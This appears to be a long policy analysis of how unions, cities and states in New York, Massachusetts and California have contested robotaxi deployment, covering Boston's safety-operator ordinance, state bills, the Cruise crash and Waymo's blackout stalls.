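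Waymo has meanwhile changed its approach, and in September a new group that it backs began campaigning for self-driving cars on traffic safety grounds. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) names Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the City Council, and Mark Schroeder, a former head of the state's motor vehicles department, as recruits to the group. That department issues the state's testing permits and would have run Hochul's pilot. The safety argument has also become easier to make locally since researchers at Hunter College retracted a July report that had rated Waymo's cars as less safe than the city's professional drivers.

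Hochul has not said that she will try again. In November, after signing a ban on toys with AI chatbots, she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). She therefore seems unlikely to loosen the rules on driverless cars soon, though she presented her last robotaxi plan as a limited measure focused on safety. Her next budget proposal, due early in 2027, would be the obvious place for another attempt.

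## Boston and Massachusetts: what changes when app drivers have a union

Massachusetts considered legalising robotaxis in the spring of 2026, soon after Governor Hochul gave up on the idea in New York, and dropped it just as quickly. The politics were similar, except that Uber and Lyft drivers in Massachusetts were about to get a union with a legal right to bargain for them, the first in the country.

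### How independent contractors got a union

In 2020 Maura Healey, then Massachusetts attorney general and now governor, sued Uber and Lyft, arguing that their drivers were employees. Her successor, Andrea Campbell, settled with the companies for minimum pay and benefits, according to MASSterList's *Healey scores union points, hails App Drivers Union as Waymo idles*. Curtis (2026), *Massachusetts Is on Track to Destroy Rideshare*, gives the minimum as $32.50 an hour. The drivers remained independent contractors, so federal law still gave them no right to bargain collectively.

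Two rival campaigns collected signatures for the 2024 ballot. The Machinists union and its allies wanted bargaining rights for drivers, while the app companies wanted a law declaring that drivers were not employees, the Greenfield Recorder reported. Only the union measure, Question 3, reached the ballot, and voters approved it that November. It lets drivers unionise and bargain collectively while remaining contractors, according to PBS's *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union*.

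A union needs the support of only 25% of active drivers to win certification. The App Drivers Union began organising in January 2025 and reached 32%, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026). The state certified it on 22 May 2026 as the only union for drivers at Uber, Lyft and three smaller companies, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*. About two-thirds of active drivers had not signed up with the union that now represents them. Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in Massachusetts Form First US Ride-Share Union* (2026) puts the number of drivers at nearly 70,000. Governing's *Massachusetts Drivers Make History With First-Ever Rideshare Union* gives more than 100,000, perhaps because it counts more occasional drivers.

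The union's legal position is also untested. Separate businesses that agree on their prices can break federal antitrust law, and a driver who is a contractor is legally a business. Newsday (2026) reported that some scholars think the state's bargaining system is open to challenge.

Even if the system survives, the union can't use it against Waymo, which has no drivers to bargain for. The rights that the D.C. bill offered drivers in November had the same limit. To keep robotaxis out of Massachusetts, the App Drivers Union has to lobby, as drivers' groups without bargaining rights did in New York. It lobbies through Labor United Against Waymo, a coalition with Teamsters Local 25, 32BJ SEIU and the Machinists' District 15. The Teamsters called it the first mass campaign of its kind outside California.

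### The Boston ordinance, step by step

The coalition's first target was Boston's city council. Two councillors, Henry Santana and Erin Murphy, proposed an ordinance in July 2025, and the council referred it to a committee on 6 August, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the ordinance but described its mechanism in detail in *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos*. It had four steps:

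1. No commercial self-driving service could operate in Boston until the city had completed a study of the effects on traffic and employment.
2. An advisory board of city officials and union representatives would be responsible for the study. The App Drivers Union, the Greater Boston Labor Council, the Teamsters and the United Food and Commercial Workers would each have a seat.
3. The board would advise the mayor on whether to allow self-driving services at all.
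4. The mayor could then create permits, but every permit would have to require a "human safety operator" in the car.

The ban in the first step could have lasted a long time. D.C.'s study took three and a half years longer than the law allowed. In Boston, the board responsible for finishing the study would have included organisations whose members stood to lose work. Drivers deserve a say in a study of their own jobs, but Reason's account mentions no seats for disabled riders or the companies, both of whom had reason to want it finished.

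The fourth step made much of the study pointless, because the mayor could not have permitted driverless cars even if the board found that they were safer than human drivers and eliminated no jobs. The Teamsters described the ordinance as setting up a study and a board whose assessments would "guide future rules", but the ordinance already contained the most important rule.

It is also unclear how much the ordinance would have changed in practice. Massachusetts law already did not allow driverless service, and the state bill that Waymo supported would have overridden any city ban. The ordinance would have mattered most if the state had legalised robotaxis and left cities free to restrict them. Until then, its main use was political, because it gave the unions a public forum and showed state legislators that their largest city had doubts.

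### What a person in the car costs

A safety-operator rule leaves a company paying for both a robotaxi and a person to sit in it. Waymo's fleet averages about 125 rides per car per week. Suppose a car is on the road for 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, and the operator earns $32.50 an hour, the minimum for app drivers. The operator then costs

112 × $32.50 ÷ 125 = about $29 per ride.

At $25 an hour, the lowest rate Tesla has advertised for safety operators in New York, the figure is still about $22. The company also has to pay for the car, its sensors, charging, cleaning and remote support.

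An ordinary Uber ride has to cover less labour cost to break even than a robotaxi ride under the Boston rule. Uber's $32.50 hourly minimum applies only while a driver is carrying a passenger or on the way to one, so the driver must be paid at least $16.25 for a trip that takes half an hour in total. The driver also supplies the car and bears the cost of waiting. A robotaxi company subject to the Boston rule would therefore have higher costs than Uber without being able to offer a cheaper service, and would do better to run conventional taxis.

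This is why Matthew Walsh, who runs Waymo's state and local policy in the region, called the ordinance "an unprecedented ban". Its text allowed permits, but he was right about the effect. A company might accept the cost for a few months of testing, but no company could build a business on it. The rule would have protected drivers' work by keeping robotaxis away, and it would have created few jobs for safety operators.

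The rule would also have hurt Uber, since a hybrid network saves on labour only if its robotaxis can run without staff on board.

With an operator aboard, passengers would still be safer if the software drives better than people do, but they would lose the option of riding alone. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, told state legislators in June 2025 that some people can't have another person in the car, or don't want one, for medical or personal reasons. Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars* reported her testimony.

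### The hearings of July and October 2025

The council held a four-hour hearing on self-driving cars in July 2025 and a hearing on the ordinance itself on 28 October. Drivers rallied outside City Hall both times.

The unions argued mainly about jobs. Steve South, secretary-treasurer of Teamsters Local 25, said in July that rideshare jobs were "under attack by Waymo". Walsh replied that the industry would create 100,000 jobs over the next decade and that Waymo would not replace Uber and Lyft "overnight", according to GovTech's *Boston Hearing Surfaces Concerns About Self-Driving Cars*. His figure covered the whole industry, so it was little reassurance to a driver in Boston. Darlene Lombos of the Greater Boston Labor Council had told reporters in June that robotaxis would displace all 70,000 app drivers, along with tens of thousands of Teamsters. Her claim assumes robotaxis would take every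 ride in the state, which is unrealistic.

Sharon Durkan, who chaired the July hearing, cited news reports that Waymo already had 27% of ride-hailing trips in San Francisco and about 20% of Uber's rides in Austin. The city's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, said that more than 40% of the state's 91 million ride-hailing trips in 2024 began in Boston, GBH reported. That is about 100,000 trips a day, more than Waymo now provides in the whole country. If Waymo reached its San Francisco share in Boston, it would take about 27,000 trips a day from drivers and need roughly 1,500 robotaxis, at its current number of trips per vehicle.

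The argument over safety was partly about which harms to count. Walsh said that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Franklin-Hodge asked the council to imagine a Waymo stuck at a light on a narrow street in the North End with a fire engine behind it. "These kinds of concerns don't show up in the stats," he said. Both men could be right, since crash statistics don't include a car that delays a fire engine without hitting anything. In October Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and Teamster, warned that a patient could die because of a frozen robotaxi.

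Sam Dillon, president of the firefighters' union, warned about medical emergencies in robotaxis. An Uber driver, he said, can call 911 immediately if a passenger has a heart attack or an overdose. Drivers gave examples. Chiem Klot, who has driven for Uber for nine years, described running every red light to get a man with a piece of metal in his neck to the hospital. A robotaxi passenger in that condition would have to call for help or hope that a remote operator noticed.

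A safety operator would address most of these objections, which is the best argument for the rule. Narrower rules could address some of them at much lower cost. For example, the city could require a company to get someone to a stalled car within minutes, or to give firefighters a way to move it.

Franklin-Hodge also doubted that experience elsewhere would carry over to Boston. He said Waymo had started in Phoenix because that city was "built for the car". He warned that Bostonians would not tolerate cars that drove "like a confused out-of-state tourist". Walsh replied that Boston was not so different from the cities where Waymo already operated. His colleague David Margines acknowledged that the company was still testing its cars for snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, so this winter should provide better evidence than either side had in 2025.

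Disability groups gave Waymo its strongest support. Greg Donnelly, who runs the Carroll Center for the Blind, said in October that human drivers "routinely" refuse blind riders (Cristantiello, 2025, *‘Attack on our way of life’*). In July, Carl Richardson, who coordinates disability access at the State House, had answered the unions with an argument about jobs, saying that he had turned some down because he had no way of getting to them.

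Alfred Potter, a member of the App Drivers Union, described a different kind of need. He had driven a 90-year-old man home from hospital and found him a toilet on the way. A city with both services could help Potter's passengers and Donnelly's members, at least while enough human drivers remained. The ordinance would have kept Potter's service but denied Donnelly's members the alternative they wanted.

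Councillors had mixed views of the company. Durkan saw a benefit for people in her district who finish work after public transport has stopped, but thought the city should solve that problem. Santana worried about a "slippery slope" to other kinds of driving. Michael Scarpa, a DHL driver and Teamster, agreed and asked, "when does it stop?"

The day after the October hearing, the committee's chair, Gabriela Coletta Zapata, said the ordinance needed more work before a vote, according to Claims Journal. The council does not appear to have voted on it since. Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, had mocked the ordinance as a ban "based entirely on vibes", but the company gained little from the delay because state law still kept its driverless cars out.

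### Two state bills and a failed ballot measure

In the Massachusetts Legislature, the companies and the unions each backed a bill. Waymo supported *An Act relative to providing multimodal transportation technologies* (2025), which Senator William Driscoll introduced as S.2379. The House version was H.3634. The bill would have the state transport department license driverless cars and would count the automated system as the driver under traffic law. Companies would need $1 million of liability coverage, a fifth of what the D.C. and New Jersey bills required.

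The bill would have left cities almost nothing to decide. Section 11 would have barred local governments and state agencies from imposing taxes, fees or performance standards specific to driverless cars beyond those in the bill. Pete Wilson of the advocacy group Transportation for Massachusetts objected that driverless-car companies would not have to report data as Uber and Lyft do. Walsh said Waymo would pay the same fees as Uber and Lyft if it registered as a ride-hailing company, but the bill did not require this.

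The bill also did not address the firefighters' complaint. A company would have to give police and state officials a plan explaining how to contact its staff and remove a car from the road, but the bill does not mention fire departments.

One provision, which looks like an offer to the Teamsters, would still require a human driver in vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more. But many delivery vans weigh less than that, and lorry drivers had good reason to doubt that the protection would last, because the Chamber of Progress was already asking legislators to drop it.

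The Teamsters and the App Drivers Union lobbied for a bill by Representative Jessica Giannino and Senator Paul Feeney (H.3669 and S.2393) that would require a human operator in every self-driving vehicle. The state police association and the AFL-CIO joined them, according to the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025). The Teamsters have sought similar laws in California.

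The transport committee sent both bills to study, which in Massachusetts usually kills a bill without formally rejecting it. The House version of Waymo's bill went to study on 6 April 2026, and the unions' House bill followed on 9 April in *House No. 5328* (2026). The committee put both Senate versions into a single order, *Senate No. 3245* (2026), on 31 July. This was a bigger setback for Waymo, which needed the permission in its bill to start, than for the unions, whose bill would have added an extra safeguard. Either side can try again when a new legislature meets in January 2027.

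The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Initiative Petition for a Law Relative to the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a proposed ballot measure, would have let voters decide whether to require a safety operator in any self-driving vehicle carrying passengers or goods. Its text began by referring to vehicles "registered in this state", so a company might have argued that cars registered elsewhere were exempt. Tesla's Cybercabs in New York, for example, carry Texas plates.

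The Athol Daily News reported that supporters needed 74,574 signatures by 19 November 2025 and did not get enough. Most of the remaining campaigns had paid people to collect signatures. Driverless service was already illegal, so the unions may have decided that a long campaign against a well-funded Waymo was a poor use of their money. None of the 18 petitions on the state's list for 2026 concerns robotaxis.

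The measure might have been popular. In March 2026 the coalition published a poll in which 68% of voters supported a safety-operator rule and three-quarters opposed driverless vehicles, according to MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo*. The coalition paid for the poll, which covered 500 people statewide. Opposition in Boston was lower, at two-thirds, but a sample of that size would normally include only about 50 Bostonians, too few for a reliable estimate of opinion in the city. Teicher cited a petition for self-driving cars with more than 40,000 signatures, though a petition counts only supporters. Teicher also argued, perhaps correctly, that people change their minds once they can ride in one.

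### How robotaxis dropped out of the Mass Wins Act

Waymo announced in February 2026 that it planned to come to Boston. Its specialists would drive the cars until the law changed, according to Agency Checklists (2026). At about the same time, a business leader named Ash said the state was in a fight to "stay relevant". Healey's administration was receptive. Her economic development secretary, Eric Paley, was preparing the Mass Wins Act, a bill to attract investment, and considered using it to legalise driverless services.

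The Boston Globe reported on 30 November 2026 that the Healey administration dropped its driverless-car plan after Paley met labour leaders. They told him in April and May that it could cost union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport, according to Bennett's summary of the story, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (2026). The bill contained no robotaxi language, and neither chamber added any.

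The dates suggest that the new drivers' union played a smaller role in the victory than Wilkins (2026) gives it in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. The Massachusetts Governor's Office's *Governor Healey Files Mass Wins Act to Create Jobs, Lower Costs* (2026) is dated 16 April, so the meetings in May could only have stopped a later addition. The state did not certify the union until 22 May. The House had also sent Waymo's bill to study ten days before Healey filed hers, so including a driverless car permit would have meant asking legislators to revive a proposal they had just shelved.

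The App Drivers Union took part, but so did older unions with more voting members and closer ties to Healey. She was running for re-election that year, and some of those unions were unhappy with her, partly because state agencies were adopting AI. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". New York's governor had dropped a similar plan in February, though app drivers there have no certified union. An alliance between drivers and established unions seems to be enough to stop a governor's plan, whether or not the drivers have bargaining rights.

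Certification may matter more from now on because it gives drivers a permanent organisation and politicians a reason to be seen with them. On 26 May Healey celebrated with the union on the State House steps, in front of a sign that read "Waymo Keep Out". She would not endorse the sign and told reporters only that her administration was looking at the issue, including safety and weather. Paley told the Globe that the conversations would continue. The unions are still campaigning, and in October they testified against Waymo in neighbouring Cambridge (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

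### Uber and Lyft across the table

Uber and Lyft do not appear in press accounts of the Boston hearings or of Paley's meetings, and neither seems to have taken a public position on the two state bills. Paley was an early investor in Uber, but nothing suggests that the company asked him to propose the language or to drop it.

Both companies had reason to dislike both bills. The unions' bill would have made hybrid networks illegal, or at least pointless. Waymo's bill would have let Waymo open its own app in Boston without having to use human drivers. The failure of both bills suits Uber for now, but not indefinitely, because the company has named Boston among the cities it wants to open to robotaxis.

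Higher pay for drivers would give Uber more reason to use robotaxis, as the company warned in its white paper. But Uber would be unwise to campaign openly for robotaxis while negotiating its first union contract with the 70,000 drivers the cars could replace.

The negotiations could also test how far Uber's proposed human-share rule is meant to help drivers. The App Drivers Union could ask Uber to commit by contract to the New Jersey draft's 85% human share on its own app in Massachusetts, if the state ever legalises robotaxis. The promise would be easy for Uber to keep while it has few robotaxis, but it would not bind Waymo. If Uber refused, it would be hard to believe that it wanted the New Jersey rule mainly for the drivers' sake.

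## San Francisco and San Diego: cities that object while California decides

California's state government has allowed robotaxis, and city councils have little say in the matter. San Francisco asked for more restraint in 2023 and San Diego objected in early 2026, but Waymo now operates in both cities. Boston's city council has just as little say over the state law that keeps robotaxis out of Boston.

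### Two state permits and a right to protest

California has allowed self-driving tests with a driver in the car since 2014 and driverless cars since 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive. A company describes the areas and conditions its cars can handle, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The company must go back to the DMV before expanding into a new area.

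The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. It asks for the DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how riders will find the right car and reach a person during the trip, and what the company will do if someone outside threatens them. The commission leaves the safety of the driving to the DMV. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), which approves Waymo's latest expansion, describes this division of work.

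A company's first application goes to the commissioners for a vote. Later expansions go to the commission's staff, who check only that the updated safety plan meets the existing rules. Anyone can protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, such as a lack of proper notice or serious errors in the company's data. A city can't object on policy grounds to something the commission has already authorised. According to Waymo, the commission considered giving cities a veto when it wrote these rules in 2020, but refused because that would have created a patchwork of local regulations.

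Waymo has applied to the commission four times and won every time.

| Area in the application | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
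| Much of the rest of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Several objectors asked the commissioners to review the second approval, which staff had given. The commissioners upheld it in June 2024.

### San Francisco's warning and the vote of August 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began San Francisco's first paid driverless service in June 2022. It could carry passengers only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo wanted to follow with a fleet of unlimited size on more than 95% of the city's road miles, as Fortune (2023) reported.

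In January 2023 San Francisco's officials told the commission that they were excited about robotaxi technology but wanted "further restraint and demonstrated improved performance" before paid service spread across the city. Their letter described a series of 911 calls about robotaxis that had stopped in traffic or were driving erratically. Some of the cars blocked a lane for a few minutes and others for hours. Many of the failures were on downtown streets, bus routes and the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen.

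The city's evidence was incomplete, as its officials knew. Most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to see them, and many people wouldn't think of calling 911 about a stationary car. The city couldn't get better figures from the state either, because the DMV's rules didn't require companies to report stalled robotaxis. The DMV was learning about them from social media and the news.

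The commission approved Waymo's application on 10 August 2023, by three votes to one, and let Cruise charge for rides at all hours. Within days Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine.

The DMV had no formal penalty for this short of suspending or revoking Cruise's permit. Instead, it persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Another state agency had allowed Cruise to expand earlier that month.

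### What Cruise did not tell the regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible for a driverless car after a collision, but Cruise's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that a person was underneath.

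Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video stopped before the dragging, which the department learned about from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to play it in full, but that bad internet connections had interfered in some meetings and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

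That explanation doesn't account for Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA, which also left out the dragging. The agency fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, and that November the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise never got them back. General Motors stopped paying for the robotaxi business in late 2024 and confirmed in February 2025 that the service would not return. GM still uses some of the technology for driver assistance in its cars.

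### How well the state's oversight worked

A refusal by the commission in August would not have prevented this crash, because the commission controls fares, and Cruise's DMV permits would still have let it drive around the city without paying passengers. To keep that car off the street, San Francisco would have needed power over the driving itself. The city's officials had also complained mostly about cars that blocked traffic, so the crash does not show that they were right and the commission wrong.

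San Francisco does look right about the pace of expansion. Its officials had asked the state to wait for evidence of better performance, but the commission went ahead while the state had no count of how often the cars got stuck. The commission's rules required it to check whether Waymo's application was complete, which is much easier to determine than whether the city's streets were ready for more robotaxis.

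The DMV eventually acted decisively, but it relied heavily on Cruise for information. City permits would not necessarily have solved that problem, although a city has its own police and firefighters at crash scenes and may learn things from them that the DMV does not.

The lack of milder penalties also made enforcement erratic. By June 2026 the DMV had formally acted against only two self-driving companies. One was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021 after a rounding error shut down its driving software. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit even though it fixed the error immediately, while companies whose cars repeatedly blocked traffic kept theirs.

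Cruise's exit also left Waymo with no competitor in paid driverless rides in California. Uber now warns other cities about this monopoly, which arose partly because a regulator shut down Cruise after the company had misled it.

### The Teamsters' bills, and two vetoes

In 2024 the Teamsters backed SB 915, a bill by Senator Dave Cortese that would have let cities issue their own robotaxi permits. KTVU's *California 'Waymo' bill aims to give cities more authority* described it as gaining momentum soon after the state approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles. Waymo and technology trade groups opposed the bill, arguing that it would create a patchwork of local rules. The bill passed the Senate but died in the Assembly.

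Los Angeles has continued to ask for such powers. In *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*, a memo to the council, the city's transport department recommended supporting state bills for local control (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025).

The union had a more direct interest in trucks. In 2023 it backed AB 316, by Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, which would have required a trained person in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The California Labor Federation also lobbied for the bill. Self-driving truck companies and business groups lobbied against it. Governor Gavin Newsom's economic development office did too, warning that companies would leave California.

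Legislators passed AB 316 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, ten days before the Cruise crash. He wrote that the DMV already had enough authority over autonomous trucks. Aguiar-Curry brought the proposal back in 2024 as AB 2286, and Newsom vetoed that too.

The DMV still banned heavy driverless trucks at the time of both vetoes, so the bills would have protected jobs that the trucks did not yet threaten. The DMV lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. A company must now drive 500,000 test miles with a person in the truck and another 500,000 without one before it can offer commercial driverless service, though only 100,000 miles of each need to be in California. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* notes that companies must also submit safety cases, structured arguments that the trucks are safe enough.

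The testing takes time, but there is no permanent job in the cab once it ends. Industry representatives told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), that the trucks could run almost 24 hours a day because they don't need rest breaks, an advantage over human drivers that threatens the members of a truck drivers' union.

Unions in Massachusetts got what they wanted when the governor dropped a plan. California law already allowed robotaxis, so the Teamsters there needed Governor Gavin Newsom to sign a bill, and a large majority in the legislature wasn't enough. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, which gives the Teamsters a reason to try again.

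A narrower bill, Assembly member Phil Ting's AB 1777, did become law in 2024. It responded to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials by requiring robotaxi companies to run an emergency phone line and letting police report the cars' traffic violations. It did not give cities a veto or require a human in the car. Newsom seems to have been willing to regulate how the cars behave around fire engines, but not to let cities or unions decide whether companies could operate robotaxis.

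### Market Street, by invitation

In 2025 San Francisco's new mayor, Daniel Lurie, invited Waymo onto Market Street, which the city had closed to private cars five years earlier. The street runs through the city's main business district, where shops and hotels were still recovering from the pandemic. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street* described adding more ways to get downtown as part of the area's "comeback".

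From 26 August, Waymo could pick up and drop off passengers at up to seven places on Market Street for 18 hours a day, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. and from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m. Human drivers on Uber and Lyft could do so only in the companies' more expensive black cars, and only for the 11 hours from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Uber still praised Mayor Lurie's leadership. The arrangement gave the company access it hadn't had before, which it might have lost by arguing over the extra seven hours. Lurie had given a driverless service better access than a human-driven one, roughly the reverse of what Uber was soon asking other governments to do.

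Market Street is an exception to the rule that California's cities can only comment. The state's permits had not opened the street to Waymo, so the company needed the city's agreement. San Francisco used this to get shared data, fixed loading zones and a trial period to watch for bus delays. It could not have demanded the same terms for its other streets, where Waymo already had permission to drive.

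Lurie had good reason to be friendly, because a mayor who can't keep robotaxis out gains little by opposing them and may get some credit for the tourists and investment they bring. The chambers of commerce in San Francisco, San José, Sacramento and San Diego, along with hotel and restaurant groups, all supported Waymo's 2026 application to the commission.

### The blackout of December 2025

A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo later said that the cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote operator, and that the blackout produced more requests than the operators could answer promptly.

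City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and the company left one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

Human drivers also get confused when traffic lights fail, but robotaxis all wait for the same few people to answer. As Boston's chief of streets had pointed out that July, crash statistics don't include this kind of harm. San Francisco's letter of January 2023 had described the same problem in individual cars.

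Waymo changed its software to handle blackouts better. The state had already been rewriting its rules for more than a year, partly to carry out AB 1777.

### New state rules and a ticket without a fine

Since 1 July 2026, robotaxi companies have had to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. The person who answers must know what the car is doing and be able to immobilise it. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, but only while the emergency lasts. This is probably the most useful power local governments have gained over robotaxis.

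The DMV's April 2026 rules also gave the department the milder penalties it had lacked in 2023. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or territory, keep its cars off certain types of road, or require a person in the car under certain conditions. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction once it has data showing that it has fixed the problem. New companies must test ordinary-sized cars for 50,000 miles with a person inside before they can apply for a driverless permit.

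The best-known change lets police cite a robotaxi company when its car breaks a traffic law. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* calls the citations tickets, but they work rather differently:

1. An officer who sees a violation fills in a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" and leaves it in the car with the registration papers.
2. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.
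3. The DMV can ask the company for video and data about the car's speed, steering and braking.
4. The DMV decides what to do, if anything.

The notice carries no set fine. A human driver who runs a red light has to pay a fine, and can lose their licence after enough violations. The Assembly's paper says it is unclear what would happen to a robotaxi company after any number of notices. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the paper found no clear way for them to check that the company has passed the notice on. It is strange that, after Cruise, the state designed a system in which the DMV still relies on a company to hand over evidence against itself.

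The new reporting rules have a similar weakness. Companies now have to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it was there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway track. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Many of those 1,593 stops in the December blackout might not count, because Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips. A similar blackout could therefore produce few reports.

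Cortese proposed stronger penalties in another bill, SB 1246, in 2026. A resolution for the Los Angeles City Council (2026) to support the bill lists fines of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency operations, payable to the local government, and $5,000 for each violation of the rules on staffing and response times. A company could lose its permit after three violations. Companies would also have to publish monthly figures on their stoppages.

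If each of the 31 calls during the blackout had led to the maximum fine for one vehicle, Waymo would have owed $310,000, about what the Alphabet division that includes it loses every 20 minutes. A company that size would care more about its permit than about these fines, and probably more about the monthly figures too, which would let every other city see how often its cars get stuck.

The state has done less for workers. Remote operators need a driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts, so companies can put these jobs overseas. The rules also don't limit the hours of people who drive ordinary robotaxis remotely, although a taxi or Uber driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day.

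### From the Fourth of July to Congress

The new emergency-line rule had been in effect for three days when Waymo's cars blocked intersections near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, after the Fourth of July fireworks. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars worsened already heavy congestion in the area. Robotaxis didn't cause all of that night's traffic, but there was no blackout this time, and Waymo could have planned for the crowds because the city holds fireworks on the same date every year.

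Lurie had once called Waymo's cars "safe and sustainable". In July he demanded in a letter that robotaxi companies prove they were ready before deploying, according to EVwire. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the company and the city shared a goal and would keep working together.

On 28 July Lurie endorsed a bill in Congress by Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies south of the city. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) called this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image. San Francisco's transit and public safety officials also supported the bill. Lurie said the bill would give local governments and companies "a clear framework for coordinating during emergencies".

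San Francisco went to Washington because it could not write those rules itself and California's new rules had not prevented the July jams. A federal law would also help cities in states with weaker rules. Seeking help there is risky for a city, though, because other bills in Congress would take more power away from states and cities.

Lurie's request was also modest. He wanted companies to answer the phone and plan for large events, but he did not ask for a fleet cap or the right to turn a company away. He still wanted robotaxis in San Francisco, while San Diego's politicians were less sure they wanted them in their city.

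### San Diego's protest and its resolution

The DMV opened nearly all of Southern California to Waymo on 21 November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* described a permit area that now reached the Mexican border. Earlier that month, Waymo had announced it was coming to San Diego.

The Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the San Diego area's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, was the first local body to object. In January 2026 its board voted 12–1 to ask the legislature and Newsom to restore local control, KPBS (2026) reported. Sean Elo-Rivera, a city councilman who chairs the board's taxi committee, proposed the resolution and said no company should be able to "quietly replace people with machines" without local communities having a say.

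The board also decided to protest to both state agencies and seek a ban on driverless cars at San Diego's airport, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). The airport could give local officials the same kind of leverage San Antonio has over Waymo.

MTS told the Public Utilities Commission that Waymo's cars could stall and block buses or trolley tracks, as they had blocked San Francisco's streets during the blackout, and that they would hurt the taxi trade. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis came. The taxi committee added that its drivers already faced more local regulation than Uber and Lyft, and that robotaxis free of local rules would widen the gap.

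Waymo replied that neither protest had found anything wrong with its application, and the commission's staff agreed. The staff ruled that the cars' safety was a matter for the DMV, and that competition with taxis and local control were policy questions outside their authority. They approved the expansion on 14 August, allowing Waymo to start charging for rides that day.

Still, the protests may have had a small effect. In May the staff had asked Waymo for more information on two subjects, including how it would protect riders when something disrupted the service. MTS had raised the blackout in February. The staff could easily have asked about disruptions without MTS, but the blackout argument was the only one of the three that fell within what they could consider.

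The commission also heard from many more supporters than opponents. It received 29 responses in favour of the application, from groups that included Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition and organisations of blind people. The San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind wrote in support of Waymo's additional information in May. Many of the 29 mentioned Waymo's work with local communities, so the company had evidently built support beforehand. The level of support made no legal difference, since staff were only checking whether Waymo had met the rules, but it made it harder to claim that the whole city opposed the application.

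KPBS's headline on the result, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026), described the city's position accurately. The city council took up the issue on 14 September, after Waymo had begun admitting its first riders. An hour before the meeting, council members Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert held a news conference with transport workers and labour leaders. They said in a statement that thousands of San Diegans earned their living as taxi, ride-hailing and delivery drivers.

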